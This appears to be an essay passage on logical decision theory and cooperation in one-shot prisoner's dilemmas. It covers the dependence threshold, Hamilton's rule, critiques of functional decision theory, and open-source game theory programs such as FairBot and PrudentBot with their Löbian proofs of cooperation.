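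Fischer and Savranevski (2023), in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, define similarity as the probability that both players will choose alike. Let T be the payoff to a lone defector, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff to a lone cooperator. Their threshold for cooperating is:

(T − S)/(T − S + R − P)

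This gives 5/7 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Fischer and Savranevski let pairs of strangers meet briefly before playing one-shot games, including prisoner's dilemmas. They found that participants' choices depended on both the payoffs and how similar they thought they were to each other. They relied on participants' own impressions of similarity because there was no established way to combine attitudes, behaviour and thinking styles into an objective measure.

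These results are evidence that people respond to perceived similarity, but the definition can be misapplied. The formula works only if the other player would match the agent with the same probability whichever choice the agent made, and a high overall rate of agreement doesn't establish that. Suppose two strangers independently defect with probability 0.9 each. They will choose alike 82% of the time, which is above 5/7, yet their C is 0. Each would expect 0.3 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

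### FDT agents in an evolving population

Topper also tested FDT in a simulation of natural selection, using the payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1. The simulation began with 10,000 agents: a third were FDT agents, a third were Defectors, who always defected, and a third were Cooperators, who always cooperated. Topper treats the Defectors as CDT agents. Before each game, each agent received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. In every generation, the program paired the agents at random 100 times. It then copied 1% of them, favouring those with high scores, removed 1%, favouring those with low scores, and gave 0.1% a new type at random.

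An FDT agent that receives the signal "FDT" in the first generation is 90% sure that it has met another FDT agent. If it has, there is a 90% chance that the other agent received the same signal, and Topper assumes that FDT agents with the same signal always make the same choice. C is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the agent cooperates. The agent defects if the signal is "Defector" or "Cooperator". FDT agents average 6.8 points per game in the first generation, Defectors 6.1 and Cooperators 3.1.

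FDT agents went on to dominate the population. Topper then weakened the signal. When it was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than the Defectors. When it was right about 65% of the time, FDT agents eventually took over. These results roughly fit the formula. Once the Cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, an FDT agent who sees the signal "FDT" has a C of 0.45 if signals are 60% accurate and 0.51 if they are 65% accurate.

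FDT also did well in six runs with random payoffs, and when Defectors started with a large majority. But its success against that majority depended on the random changes of type. Without them, Defectors continued to outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one.

Topper concludes that FDT never does worse than CDT in this environment, because an FDT agent cooperates only when she expects to gain by it. That describes the simulation fairly, but Topper built the correlation into it by programming FDT agents with the same signal to make the same choice. The agents also knew the accuracy of the signals and the make-up of the population. With a 90% accurate signal, an agent with no decision theory would have done just as well in the first generation by following the rule "cooperate with anyone who seems to be my type".

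The assumption about signals also has the odd consequence that an agent who receives a mistaken "Defector" signal will defect, even if the whole population is FDT agents and they all know it. Topper acknowledges this, and would have preferred agents with the same beliefs to make the same choice, however they arrived at those beliefs.

### Hamilton's rule

Evolutionary biologists have long used a similar inequality to explain altruism between relatives. In 1964, W. D. Hamilton proposed that natural selection favours a helpful trait if r × b > c, where c is the fitness (roughly, expected offspring) the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. Dividing by b gives r > c/b, which is the same as the condition for cooperating except that r replaces C.

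Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, derived Hamilton's rule from Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory. If animals meet at random, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator. If they tend to meet their own kind, one has to calculate each strategy's expected fitness using the probabilities of meeting each type given that strategy, which is how an EDT agent calculates the value of an act. Skyrms showed that when cooperating has a fixed cost and benefit, cooperators do better than defectors if the cost is less than the benefit multiplied by P(C|C) − P(C|D). This difference is the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the probability that a defector does, and it has the same form as C.

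Hamilton had suggested adding a fraction of the relative's payoff to one's own as a shortcut. Skyrms showed that this can go wrong. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection 2, while a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator 1. Clones who always meet their own type do better by cooperating, since they get 3 instead of 2. But if each player values the other's payoff as much as her own, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to her, and one player cooperating while the other defects is worth 8. She would then want to do the opposite of the other player. Being correlated with someone is therefore not always equivalent to caring about them, even though both can lead to cooperation.

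The fallback problem has a counterpart in biology. In a simple model that van Veelen uses, an individual meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. The make-up of the population then plays the role of the fallback. A cooperator who isn't matched with its own type will almost certainly meet a defector if cooperators are rare, and another cooperator if nearly everyone cooperates. If gains from switching are unequal, Hamilton's rule can wrongly predict the direction of selection, provided that b and c stand for the actual effects of one individual's switching from defection to cooperation.

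One response is to redefine b and c as the slopes in a linear fit to fitness data. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, explains that the rule then always holds but makes no new predictions, because you must already know how the trait's frequency changed to apply it. This would be little use to someone who has yet to choose. Allen prefers van Veelen's later framework, which adds measures of relatedness when the effects of helping aren't additive. An agent whose costs vary likewise needs to know both u and v, not only their difference.

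A more basic difference between Hamilton's rule and the LDT condition is that biologists can measure r. *The inclusive fitness controversy* describes relatedness, benefit and cost as statistics about a population. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* estimated relatedness between superb starlings from 15 genetic markers in their blood. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* put helpers' average relatedness at 0.16 to the brood and 0.20 to the male they were helping. The study also measured how helping affected the survival of all the birds involved, and found that it satisfied Hamilton's rule even though it shortened the helpers' lives.

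Two people who play once have no record of earlier games between them. They could look at how often similar pairs have made the same choice, but they would have to decide which pairs count as similar. Even a perfect record would give only the evidential correlation. An EDT agent could use that correlation directly, but an LDT agent would have to leave out any part that doesn't run through her decision function. She can use the payoffs and the other player's fallback to calculate how high C has to be, but she has no comparable method for finding C itself.

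## When two agents count as running the same decision function

An LDT agent's simplest reason for linking another player's choice to her own is that both compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators, which can give the same answers even if their designs differ. The calculators don't need a common origin either. If we found a working calculator on the far side of the universe, we might conclude that humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. Yudkowsky and Soares think two species could also independently arrive at the same theory of rational choice.

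Calculators sometimes make errors, for example when a cosmic ray hits the circuitry, but these only weaken the dependence. Suppose the other player computes exactly the agent's function but does the opposite of what it returns 1% of the time. He then cooperates with probability 0.99 if the function returns "cooperate" and 0.01 if it returns "defect", so C is 0.98. With the twin payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff as long as he errs less than 49.95% of the time.

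These errors are easy to handle because they happen after the function has returned its answer. A near-copy differs earlier, in the function or its input.

### A variable for each set of beliefs

In the FDT equation, an agent sets the output of her function on P, G and x. Her goals enter through P, which she uses to calculate the value of each outcome. The variable she sets is therefore defined by all her beliefs, goals and observations. A twin who disagrees with her about the height of Mount Everest has a different P, and therefore a different variable. If she reads the equation literally, her graph has no arrow from her output to his act, so she defects.

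Yudkowsky and Soares take "the same decision function" literally in the smoking lesion problem. They use separate variables for the decision functions of people with the lesion, who love smoking, and people without it. When the agent supposes that the smoking-lover's function returns "smoke", she doesn't change her probability that the other function does too. The two functions follow the same theory and differ in one preference, yet she treats their outputs as independent. This doesn't affect her choice about smoking, but the same treatment would stop her from cooperating with a near-copy.

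Elsewhere in the same paper, Yudkowsky and Soares are much less strict. In one example, ten agents each decide whether to spend $1,000 on voting, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. They expect a group of FDT agents to vote, because each knows that the others will reason as she does. In another example, getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to an agent and takes a few dozen trips to the gym, but skipping a trip is worth $1,000 to her. An FDT agent goes this week because next week's decision is similar, so if she skips now, she should expect to keep skipping.

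Ten voters are unlikely to have identical beliefs, though, and next week the agent will remember what she did this week, so on the literal reading none of these decisions share a variable. Soares and Levinstein describe an agent as an instance of a decision algorithm "combined with credences and utilities", and they think all instances of a function vary together. If the credences are part of the function, ten voters with different beliefs compute ten functions. If the credences are only inputs, the voters compute one function on ten different inputs and could get ten different answers.

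*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* gives a case in which this matters. Someone clones a deterministic agent, tells one clone that it is a guard and the other that it is an inmate, and has them play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, the guard gets 4 and the inmate gets 3. If both defect, the guard gets 0 and the inmate gets −1. If only the guard defects, it gets 6 and the inmate gets −5. If only the inmate defects, it gets 5 and the guard gets −4. The clones have observed different things, so they have different variables. Each finds that setting its own output leaves the other's act unchanged, so both defect.

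Adding a variable for a shared computation that determines both outputs wouldn't help, because each clone would still set only its own output. The *do* operator would leave the shared computation unchanged, and therefore the other clone's act as well.

Choosing a policy helps because the agent can compare rules that cover both roles before it learns which role it has. If it is equally likely to be the guard or the inmate, cooperating in both roles yields 3.5 on average, cooperating in only one yields 0.5, and defecting in both yields −0.5. The agent therefore cooperates in both. The post's author accepted this solution after a reader pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the version of FDT that chooses policies.

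A policy specifies an action for every possible observation. Two players who began with the same beliefs and goals, and disagree now only because they have observed different things, can therefore still share a variable. But two people, or two programs from different developers, probably didn't begin with the same beliefs and goals.

### Three criteria and four cases

A looser criterion of sameness might let an LDT agent cooperate with near-copies. The table below compares three:

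- Strict identity: two players run the same function only if they run the same program, line for line, on the same inputs.
- Equal behaviour: they run the same function if they would return the same output as each other on every possible input.
- Shared description: they run the same function if one description fits how both of them reach this choice, even though it leaves out many details.

| The other player | Strict identity | Equal behaviour | Shared description |
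|---|---|---|---|
| A twin in a differently painted room | Different | Same function, different input | Same, if the description omits the colour |
| A twin with one altered line of code that never runs | Different | Same | Same |
| A twin with a different goal | Different | Different | Same, if the description omits the goal |
| A program that always cooperates | Different | Different | Different, unless the description mentions only the act |

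Most people who favour cooperating with an exact copy would presumably cooperate with the first two players too. They would defect against the program, since it cooperates whatever they do. The case of the twin with a different goal is less clear. If he wants money for a museum while the agent wants it for herself, they face the same problem and will probably solve it the same way.

Strict identity gives the right answer only for the program. It makes cooperation depend on details such as the colour of a room or code that does nothing. According to *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, even a CDT agent could cooperate with a perfect physical copy if she thought of the copy as herself, but she would stop if their rooms differed slightly in colour. The post argues that cooperation between FDT agents is fragile in much the same way.

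Mathematicians usually count two functions as the same if they give the same output for every input. Under this test, the unused line of code correctly makes no difference. The test can also handle the painted room if the agent chooses a policy for both colours. However, a difference on any single input makes two functions different, so a twin who would order another dish for lunch no longer counts as running the same function. There is also no general method for checking whether two programs always give the same outputs.

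Comparing two agents only on the game they are about to play is a poor test of whether they run the same decision function. An agent who is going to cooperate would count as running the same function as a program that always cooperates, and she would give up $1,000 for nothing. She would also need to know her own choice before she could tell whether they matched, when the match is supposed to help her choose.

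One shared description that can handle all four cases is "works out which act has the better outcome if both players choose it, and does that". It fits the agent and all three twins but excludes the program, which doesn't work anything out. It is also close to Soares's example of two people who run the same short calculation.

Choosing the description is difficult. "Does whatever best serves its goal" fits the twin who is raising money for a museum, but it also fits a twin who will defect because his goal is to keep the agent poor. "Cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas" fits the program. I can find a description that works for these four cases because the right answers seem fairly obvious in advance. FDT has no rule for finding a description when the answers aren't obvious. A broader description will generally give an agent more players to cooperate with.

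### Agents who approximate the same theory

Two agents might try to follow the same theory without following it exactly. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* points out that real agents would have to take shortcuts, such as estimating an expected value from a random sample of outcomes. Agents that take different shortcuts run different functions, so each has its own variable. Arrows run from the ideal theory's recommendation to both variables, but not between them. Setting its own output therefore doesn't change the other agent's output, so each agent defects.

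The post recommends a version of LDT that uses ordinary conditional probability instead. An agent asks what it would expect if it learned that its own function had returned "cooperate". Suppose the agent thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting, and that each agent independently follows the recommendation 90% of the time. If its own function returns "cooperate", the other agent cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it returns "defect", the probability is 0.18. C is therefore 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, whereas an agent who sets its own output puts C at 0.

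This makes cooperation much more robust, but it moves LDT closer to EDT, which also counts correlations that LDT was meant to ignore. The post acknowledges that Troll Bridge, a logical version of the smoking lesion problem, seems to favour setting the output.

Two agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple games and take shortcuts only in hard ones. The post treats each variable as a whole table of recommendations, so the agents could share one only if they drew the line between simple and hard games in the same place. This seems too demanding. If a variable stood for the recommendation in a single game, two agents who both solved that game exactly could share it, even if they classified other games differently.

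Another possibility is that each agent acts as if its own output determined what the ideal theory recommends, since it knows the other agent is trying to follow the same theory. The post describes this as plausible but questions whether it is principled. If an agent's output doesn't affect the ideal recommendation, the agent is only pretending that it does.

### Whether there is a fact about which function a system computes

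All of these proposals assume that a physical system computes some particular function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about which function it computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator outputs the negative of the sum. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same function as ours.

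MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes here, and that which algorithms they run depends on how we interpret their displays. The same would be true of a predictor who simulates an agent, so FDT would recommend taking one box on one interpretation of the simulation and two boxes on another.

One commenter on MacAskill's essay replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that their displays correspond one to one. If an agent's output is "two-box" and her simulation's is "deux boîtes", the difference doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem. This is a good answer where only the labels differ, because the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma determine which act counts as cooperating, whatever a player calls it.

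Some defenders of FDT add that the foreign calculator has to work out the ordinary sum before reversing the sign, so both displays depend on that sum even if the calculators compute different functions. Similarly, if a player worked out the agent's choice and then did the opposite, his choice would depend on her function. But C would be −1, so she would have no reason to cooperate with him.

On most accounts, a physical system runs an algorithm if its physical states can be mapped onto the algorithm's states. MacAskill also points out that many such mappings may exist for one system. Suppose that part of the US economy happened to match the FDT algorithm under one of them. An agent who supposed that her function returned a different output would then have to suppose that the economy was different too, even though the economy clearly has nothing to do with her choice.

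Abram Demski, who favours such theories, agreed in a reply to MacAskill that this is one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account. Demski thinks we need facts about computation anyway, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering. Demski also suggested that logical dependence could be subjective, as probabilities are for Bayesians, but admitted that more indeterminacy is still worse. If dependence is subjective, two players could reasonably disagree about whether they are running the same function, and so about whether to cooperate.

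A related objection is that FDT gets the order of explanation wrong. When a programmer writes a program to square numbers, it makes some sense to say that the squaring function explains the program's outputs. But nobody chose a function and then built a human brain to compute it. Critics say that a person's behaviour determines which function describes her, rather than the reverse. FDT's defenders can reply that the calculators' displays would still match either way. That may be enough for prediction, but an FDT agent also needs to know what else would change if her output changed.

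### Sudden changes in advice

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice can change because of a tiny difference in how a prediction comes about. Suppose some physical process, like the lesion, makes people likely to take one box and also puts the money in box B. An FDT agent regards this as a mere statistical correlation and takes both boxes. Now suppose instead that someone examines the process, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and fills box B for that reason. MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to recommend taking one box here, because somebody is making a prediction.

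Many cases fall in between. The person filling the box might only half understand what she is doing, or the process might gradually become more complicated until it resembles a predictor. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could change the right choice from two-boxing to one-boxing.

Vaniver, who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, denied in the comments on the essay that FDT treats the two original cases differently. Vaniver argued that in both cases the process influences the agent's decision but her decision doesn't influence the process, so she should take both boxes whether or not someone is looking. On this view, an agent needs to ask whether the predictor's evidence depends on her function's output, not whether a predictor is present.

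Demski and Vaniver also replied that every theory's advice can flip. If one hotel gradually raises its price, at some point a traveller should switch to another. This is true, but the two hotels are almost equally good at that point, so switching makes little difference. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is better than taking both by $1,000,000 × C − $1,000. If dependence is all or nothing, a tiny physical change could raise C from 0 to 0.98, and the advantage of taking one box would jump from −$1,000 to $979,000. The hotel comparison works only if dependence comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about weakened dependence suggests that it does, but they don't explain how to measure the degree when two functions differ.

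MacAskill adds that most predictors wouldn't need to run the agent's function. If Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take two, someone could predict better than chance from nationality alone. FDT would then seem to recommend taking two boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing was supposed to be its main attraction. Several commenters accepted this and thought two-boxing was right, because the agent's choice doesn't affect their nationality.

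Demski was less sure that nationality and choice are independent. Perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it influences how both they and the agent decide. If the agent's function returned a different output, those Scots might choose differently too, although that might not be enough to change the prediction.

### Correlations that survive a change of source code

A predictor might instead base its prediction on how the agent has acted in the past. To cover such cases, some defenders of FDT have proposed defining subjunctive dependence without mentioning shared functions. They suppose that someone chooses the agent's source code before she enters the situation. On their definition, a prediction depends on her to the extent that it relies on correlations that this person couldn't break by choosing different code.

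Suppose that 99% of brown-eyed people take one box, 99% of blue-eyed people take two, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. This correlation doesn't count, because one could break it by giving the agent code that always takes both boxes. The correlation does count if the predictor has instead watched the agent play many earlier games, because whatever code one chose would also have produced the agent's earlier choices, and the prediction would change with them.

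Other defenders of FDT think the original definition already covers this. Suppose the predictor has watched 100 earlier games and fills box B if the agent took one box in more than half of them. The agent's earlier selves computed the same decision function, so if she supposes that it returns "one box", she supposes that they took one box too. So the prediction depends on her function through her past behaviour. But this reply needs a fairly loose criterion of sameness, because her earlier selves had different memories.

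Critics also ask how an agent could choose her own source code. If her present code makes the choice, something must have chosen that code, and so on. Defenders answer that she chooses only how her code behaves. If she takes one box, her code will have been the kind that takes one box. An EDT agent could say the same, so this answer doesn't explain how FDT differs from EDT.

The proposal is hardest to apply to the twin case, where neither player predicts the other. The correlation survives if someone changes the agent's code before it is copied, but breaks if they change only her code afterwards. Soares and Fallenstein's two programmers differ in this way, so the definition doesn't determine which of them a deliberating agent resembles.

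Two players who came to think alike independently share no code that could be changed. Rewriting one of them at any time would leave the other unchanged, so the proposal implies that their choices are independent. It would therefore rule out cooperation between the humans and aliens who had separately discovered the same theory of rational choice, even though their calculators would give the same answer to every sum.

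## Cooperation between programs that can read each other's code

An LDT agent usually has to judge, without proof, how far another player's choice depends on her own function. But if the players are computer programs and each receives the other's code before choosing, a program can search for a mathematical proof of what its opponent will do. Researchers call the study of such games open-source game theory.

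Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) describe a simple version in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. Alice and Bob each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program reads the other's code and returns "cooperate" or "defect". Alice and Bob are then playing a larger game in which their options are programs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, a pair of programs such that neither Alice nor Bob could do better by submitting a different one.

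### A program that recognises only exact copies

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. His example, now usually called CliqueBot, is a program that compares its opponent's code with its own and cooperates only if the two are identical. It refers to its own code by quining. R. Preston McAfee had found the same solution in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. According to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, Howard wrote his version in BASIC, while McAfee's was a formula in the mathematical theory of computation.

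With the twin payoffs, two CliqueBots get $1,000,000 each. If Alice replaces hers with any other program, Bob's CliqueBot defects and she gets at most $1,000. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium in which both programs cooperate.

This equilibrium is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two CliqueBots defect against each other if they differ only in a comment, which the computer ignores. They would also defect if they were written in different programming languages. CliqueBot in effect uses strict identity as its test of sameness, so it has the same trouble with irrelevant details. A designer could give it a list of other acceptable programs, but she would have to think of each one in advance.

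### FairBot

CliqueBot checks how its opponent's code is written, but Alice cares about what the code does. Her program could run Bob's to find out. But if his program also begins by running hers, each simulation starts another and neither program ever returns an answer.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot, which instead searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is such a proof and otherwise defects. The proof has to use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about the whole numbers. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, and one can encode any string as a number, so PA can express statements about what a program returns and what has a proof.

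FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because there is a simple proof that CooperateBot cooperates. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable as long as everything PA proves about these programs is true. Barasz and colleagues also call cooperation robust if it doesn't require the two programs to have the same code.

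Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This is harder to see, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so each seems to need the other to cooperate first. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the outcome in a version of this case, and about 95% predicted defection.

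### Löb's theorem and the proof of cooperation

The proof uses Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that, for any statement S that PA can express, PA proves S if it proves "if S has a proof in PA, then S is true".

Löb's theorem implies that PA can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. This is surprising because the claim sounds harmless whatever S is. For example, let S be the false statement 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that PA is consistent, meaning that it doesn't prove a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, PA could prove this only if it also proved 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

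Now let two FairBots play, perhaps in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues reason as follows:

1. If A has a proof, then B is true, because the second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the first one does.
2. If B has a proof, then A is true, for the same reason.
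3. So if A and B both have proofs, then both are true.
4. If "A and B" has a proof, then so does each of A and B, since either follows from "A and B" in one more step.
5. So if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.
6. PA can carry out all of the reasoning so far, so it proves line 5. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "A and B".

A proof that both programs cooperate therefore exists. Each FairBot finds what it is looking for, and both cooperate.

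Line 6 turns a conditional into a fact, and Critch and colleagues outline how this works. One can use a technique like quining to write a sentence Ψ that says "if Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Suppose Ψ has a proof. PA can check that proof, so PA also proves that Ψ has one. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both programs cooperate, so by line 5 they do cooperate. This argument shows that if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is what Ψ says, so the argument is a proof of Ψ. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

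A proof about two programs that reason about each other can be finite because it can refer to itself. People usually guess wrong because they assume the proof would have to follow the first program reasoning about the second, which is reasoning about the first, and so on without end.

The derivation needs only lines 1 and 2, which describe how each program responds to a proof about the other, so the two programs don't have to compute the same function. Barasz and colleagues add that the two FairBots can use different axioms, provided that both sets can prove everything in some shared system to which Löb's theorem applies. Cooperation therefore doesn't require deciding whether the programs are "the same" in any of the senses that cause trouble for FDT.

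Similar reasoning can also lead to defection. Critch and colleagues consider a reversed FairBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it seems more generous than FairBot. A proof that both copies defect would make both defect, so a version of Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists, and the copies find it. Two copies of either program end up taking whichever act the program takes on finding a proof, so FairBot's success depends on that act being cooperation.

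### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, whereas an FDT agent would defect and take the extra $1,000. Barasz and colleagues think that if people prefer FairBot's behaviour, it is because they picture CooperateBot as a trusting person. Their counterexample is someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus is in effect playing CooperateBot, because it could have mutated into something worse but almost certainly won't, yet nobody thinks the patient should repay it by infecting her friends.

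Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- its opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot, using PA;
- its opponent would defect against DefectBot, using PA+1, which is PA with an added axiom saying that PA is consistent.

The second condition excludes CooperateBot. It needs the stronger axioms because of opponents like FairBot, which defects against DefectBot only if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires assuming that PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, but PA+1 includes it as an axiom, so PrudentBot can prove that FairBot meets the second condition. FairBot meets the first by Löb's theorem, so the two cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate in the same way.

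| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against the same program in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Only CliqueBot defects | Both defect | Both defect |
| FairBot | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| PrudentBot | Only PrudentBot defects | Both defect | Both cooperate |

All three programs are unexploitable, but only FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate robustly. PrudentBot also makes the same choices an FDT agent would make in the table's cases.

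Barasz and colleagues proved that something like the reference to DefectBot is necessary. They studied "modal agents", programs whose actions depend only on what they can prove about how an opponent acts towards them and towards other, simpler programs. If a modal agent's action depends only on how its opponent acts towards it, it cannot provably cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with it, so it can tell them apart only by how they act towards some other program.

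PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues showed that if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. They doubted that anything like TrollBot would arise naturally but had no formal way to rule such opponents out. Yudkowsky and Soares had a similar difficulty saying which decision problems are fair.

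### Limits on the length of proofs

FairBot defects if no proof of cooperation exists, but a real computer can't check infinitely many proofs to find that out. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. If k is very small, the program misses even obvious proofs. Critch and colleagues give the example of FairBot's mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot because the proof of defection is too long, but with a limit of a billion it would find the proof and defect.

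Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It implies that two bounded FairBots always cooperate once their limits on proof length are high enough. The same holds for two programs with otherwise different code, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and each searches longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. A program whose code is too tangled to analyse does not get this cooperation, even if it would have cooperated itself.

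Levine says it is still unknown how high the limit must be. Checking every string in alphabetical order would also take far too long, because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the right proof first, they will cooperate almost immediately. That seems a fair reply when the designers know roughly what their programs will face, but it helps less with an unfamiliar opponent.

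PrudentBot is harder to adapt to limited proofs. Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to programs with this limit, while Critch and colleagues thought it unclear whether existing logic was enough to show this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main obstacle as the length of one proof PrudentBot needs. To check that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search fails, and a proof that a search through proofs of up to k characters fails may itself need more than k characters. Whether it fits within the limit is tied to an open problem about how long a proof must be to show that a system contains no short contradiction.

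Duclaux and colleagues settled a question that Critch and colleagues had left open: what happens when a bounded FairBot meets its mirror image, the program made by swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code. The proof system treats the two words symmetrically, so the programs must make opposite choices. Because FairBot is unexploitable, it must defect while its mirror image cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results with the proof assistant Lean.

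### Simulating the opponent

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that doesn't use proofs. As Conitzer and Oesterheld describe it, the program cooperates outright with probability 1%. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two of these programs play each other, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. But each run has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so the chain stops after 100 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate.

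Against an opponent that always cooperates, the simulating program cooperates too. Against one that always defects, it cooperates 1% of the time, so C is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. With the twin payoffs, a player who submits DefectBot against it expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, far less than the $1,000,000 from submitting another copy. Two copies are therefore a program equilibrium, although the program isn't strictly unexploitable, because it sometimes cooperates when DefectBot defects.

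Oesterheld argued that simulation needs less computation than searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues disagree, because a proof search that tries promising hypotheses first can avoid long chains of programs reasoning about each other. Simulation is easier to understand, and it doesn't depend on how the opponent's code is written. Like FairBot, though, the simulating program cooperates with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it.

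### Searching for proofs of both acts at once

FairBot and PrudentBot search for a proof in favour of cooperating and defect if they don't find one. The LessWrong user transhumanist_atom_understander objects to this asymmetry in two posts from late 2026. The first, *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, criticises the "otherwise defect" branch because, to run such a program, a designer has to pick a proof length at which it gives up. The second, *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search*, adds that modal agents cooperate if PA is inconsistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. Hardly anyone expects PA to be inconsistent, but a program that reasons only within PA can't rule it out.

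The alternative is to search all proofs in order for a proof of either "I should cooperate" or "I should defect", and to act on whichever statement is proved first. If PA were inconsistent, the program's action would depend on the search order. If the program found neither proof, it would run forever. The difficulty is defining the two statements.

In the November post, the program cooperates if it finds a proof that "there is a proof that my opponent cooperates" before it finds a proof of its own cooperation. It cooperates with CooperateBot and with itself. But it can defect only if PA is inconsistent, so it runs forever against DefectBot. The author had wanted it to defect by finding a proof, and reported the attempt as a dead end.

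The December post has a rule that does this:

- "I should cooperate" means "there is a proof that you cooperate".
- "I should defect" means "a proof that you defect comes before any proof that I defect".

With these conditions, the program cooperates with CooperateBot, defects against DefectBot and cooperates with itself. The proof that it cooperates with itself again uses Löb's theorem, along with an intermediate result found by Anthropic's AI model Claude.

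The new program removes the arbitrary stopping point and still makes the same choices as FairBot against these three opponents. It therefore also fails to exploit CooperateBot, and there is no counterpart to PrudentBot yet. The author found the program's two conditions by having a computer try many candidates and admits to having no rationale for them, so it is not yet clear why a rational agent should use them.

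### Partial and unreliable access

Barasz and colleagues deny that their results mean that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. They call the perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial part of the setting. People can sometimes read each other well, but far less reliably than this. If Bob could show Alice's program one piece of code and run another, her program could not predict his move by proving things about the code it was shown.

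Duclaux and colleagues make this precise by supposing that each player can always replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent but takes whichever act she likes. Her opponent's program can't respond to the change, so she has the same reason to defect as in the ordinary game. If neither player randomises over programs, every program equilibrium ends in mutual defection.

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with only partial information about their opponents. Each program received the probability that its opponent was each of eight programs, and it cooperated if the opponent was likely enough to be one it would cooperate with. They measured transparency on a scale from 0, where the programs learned nothing about each other, to 1, where they could identify each other exactly.

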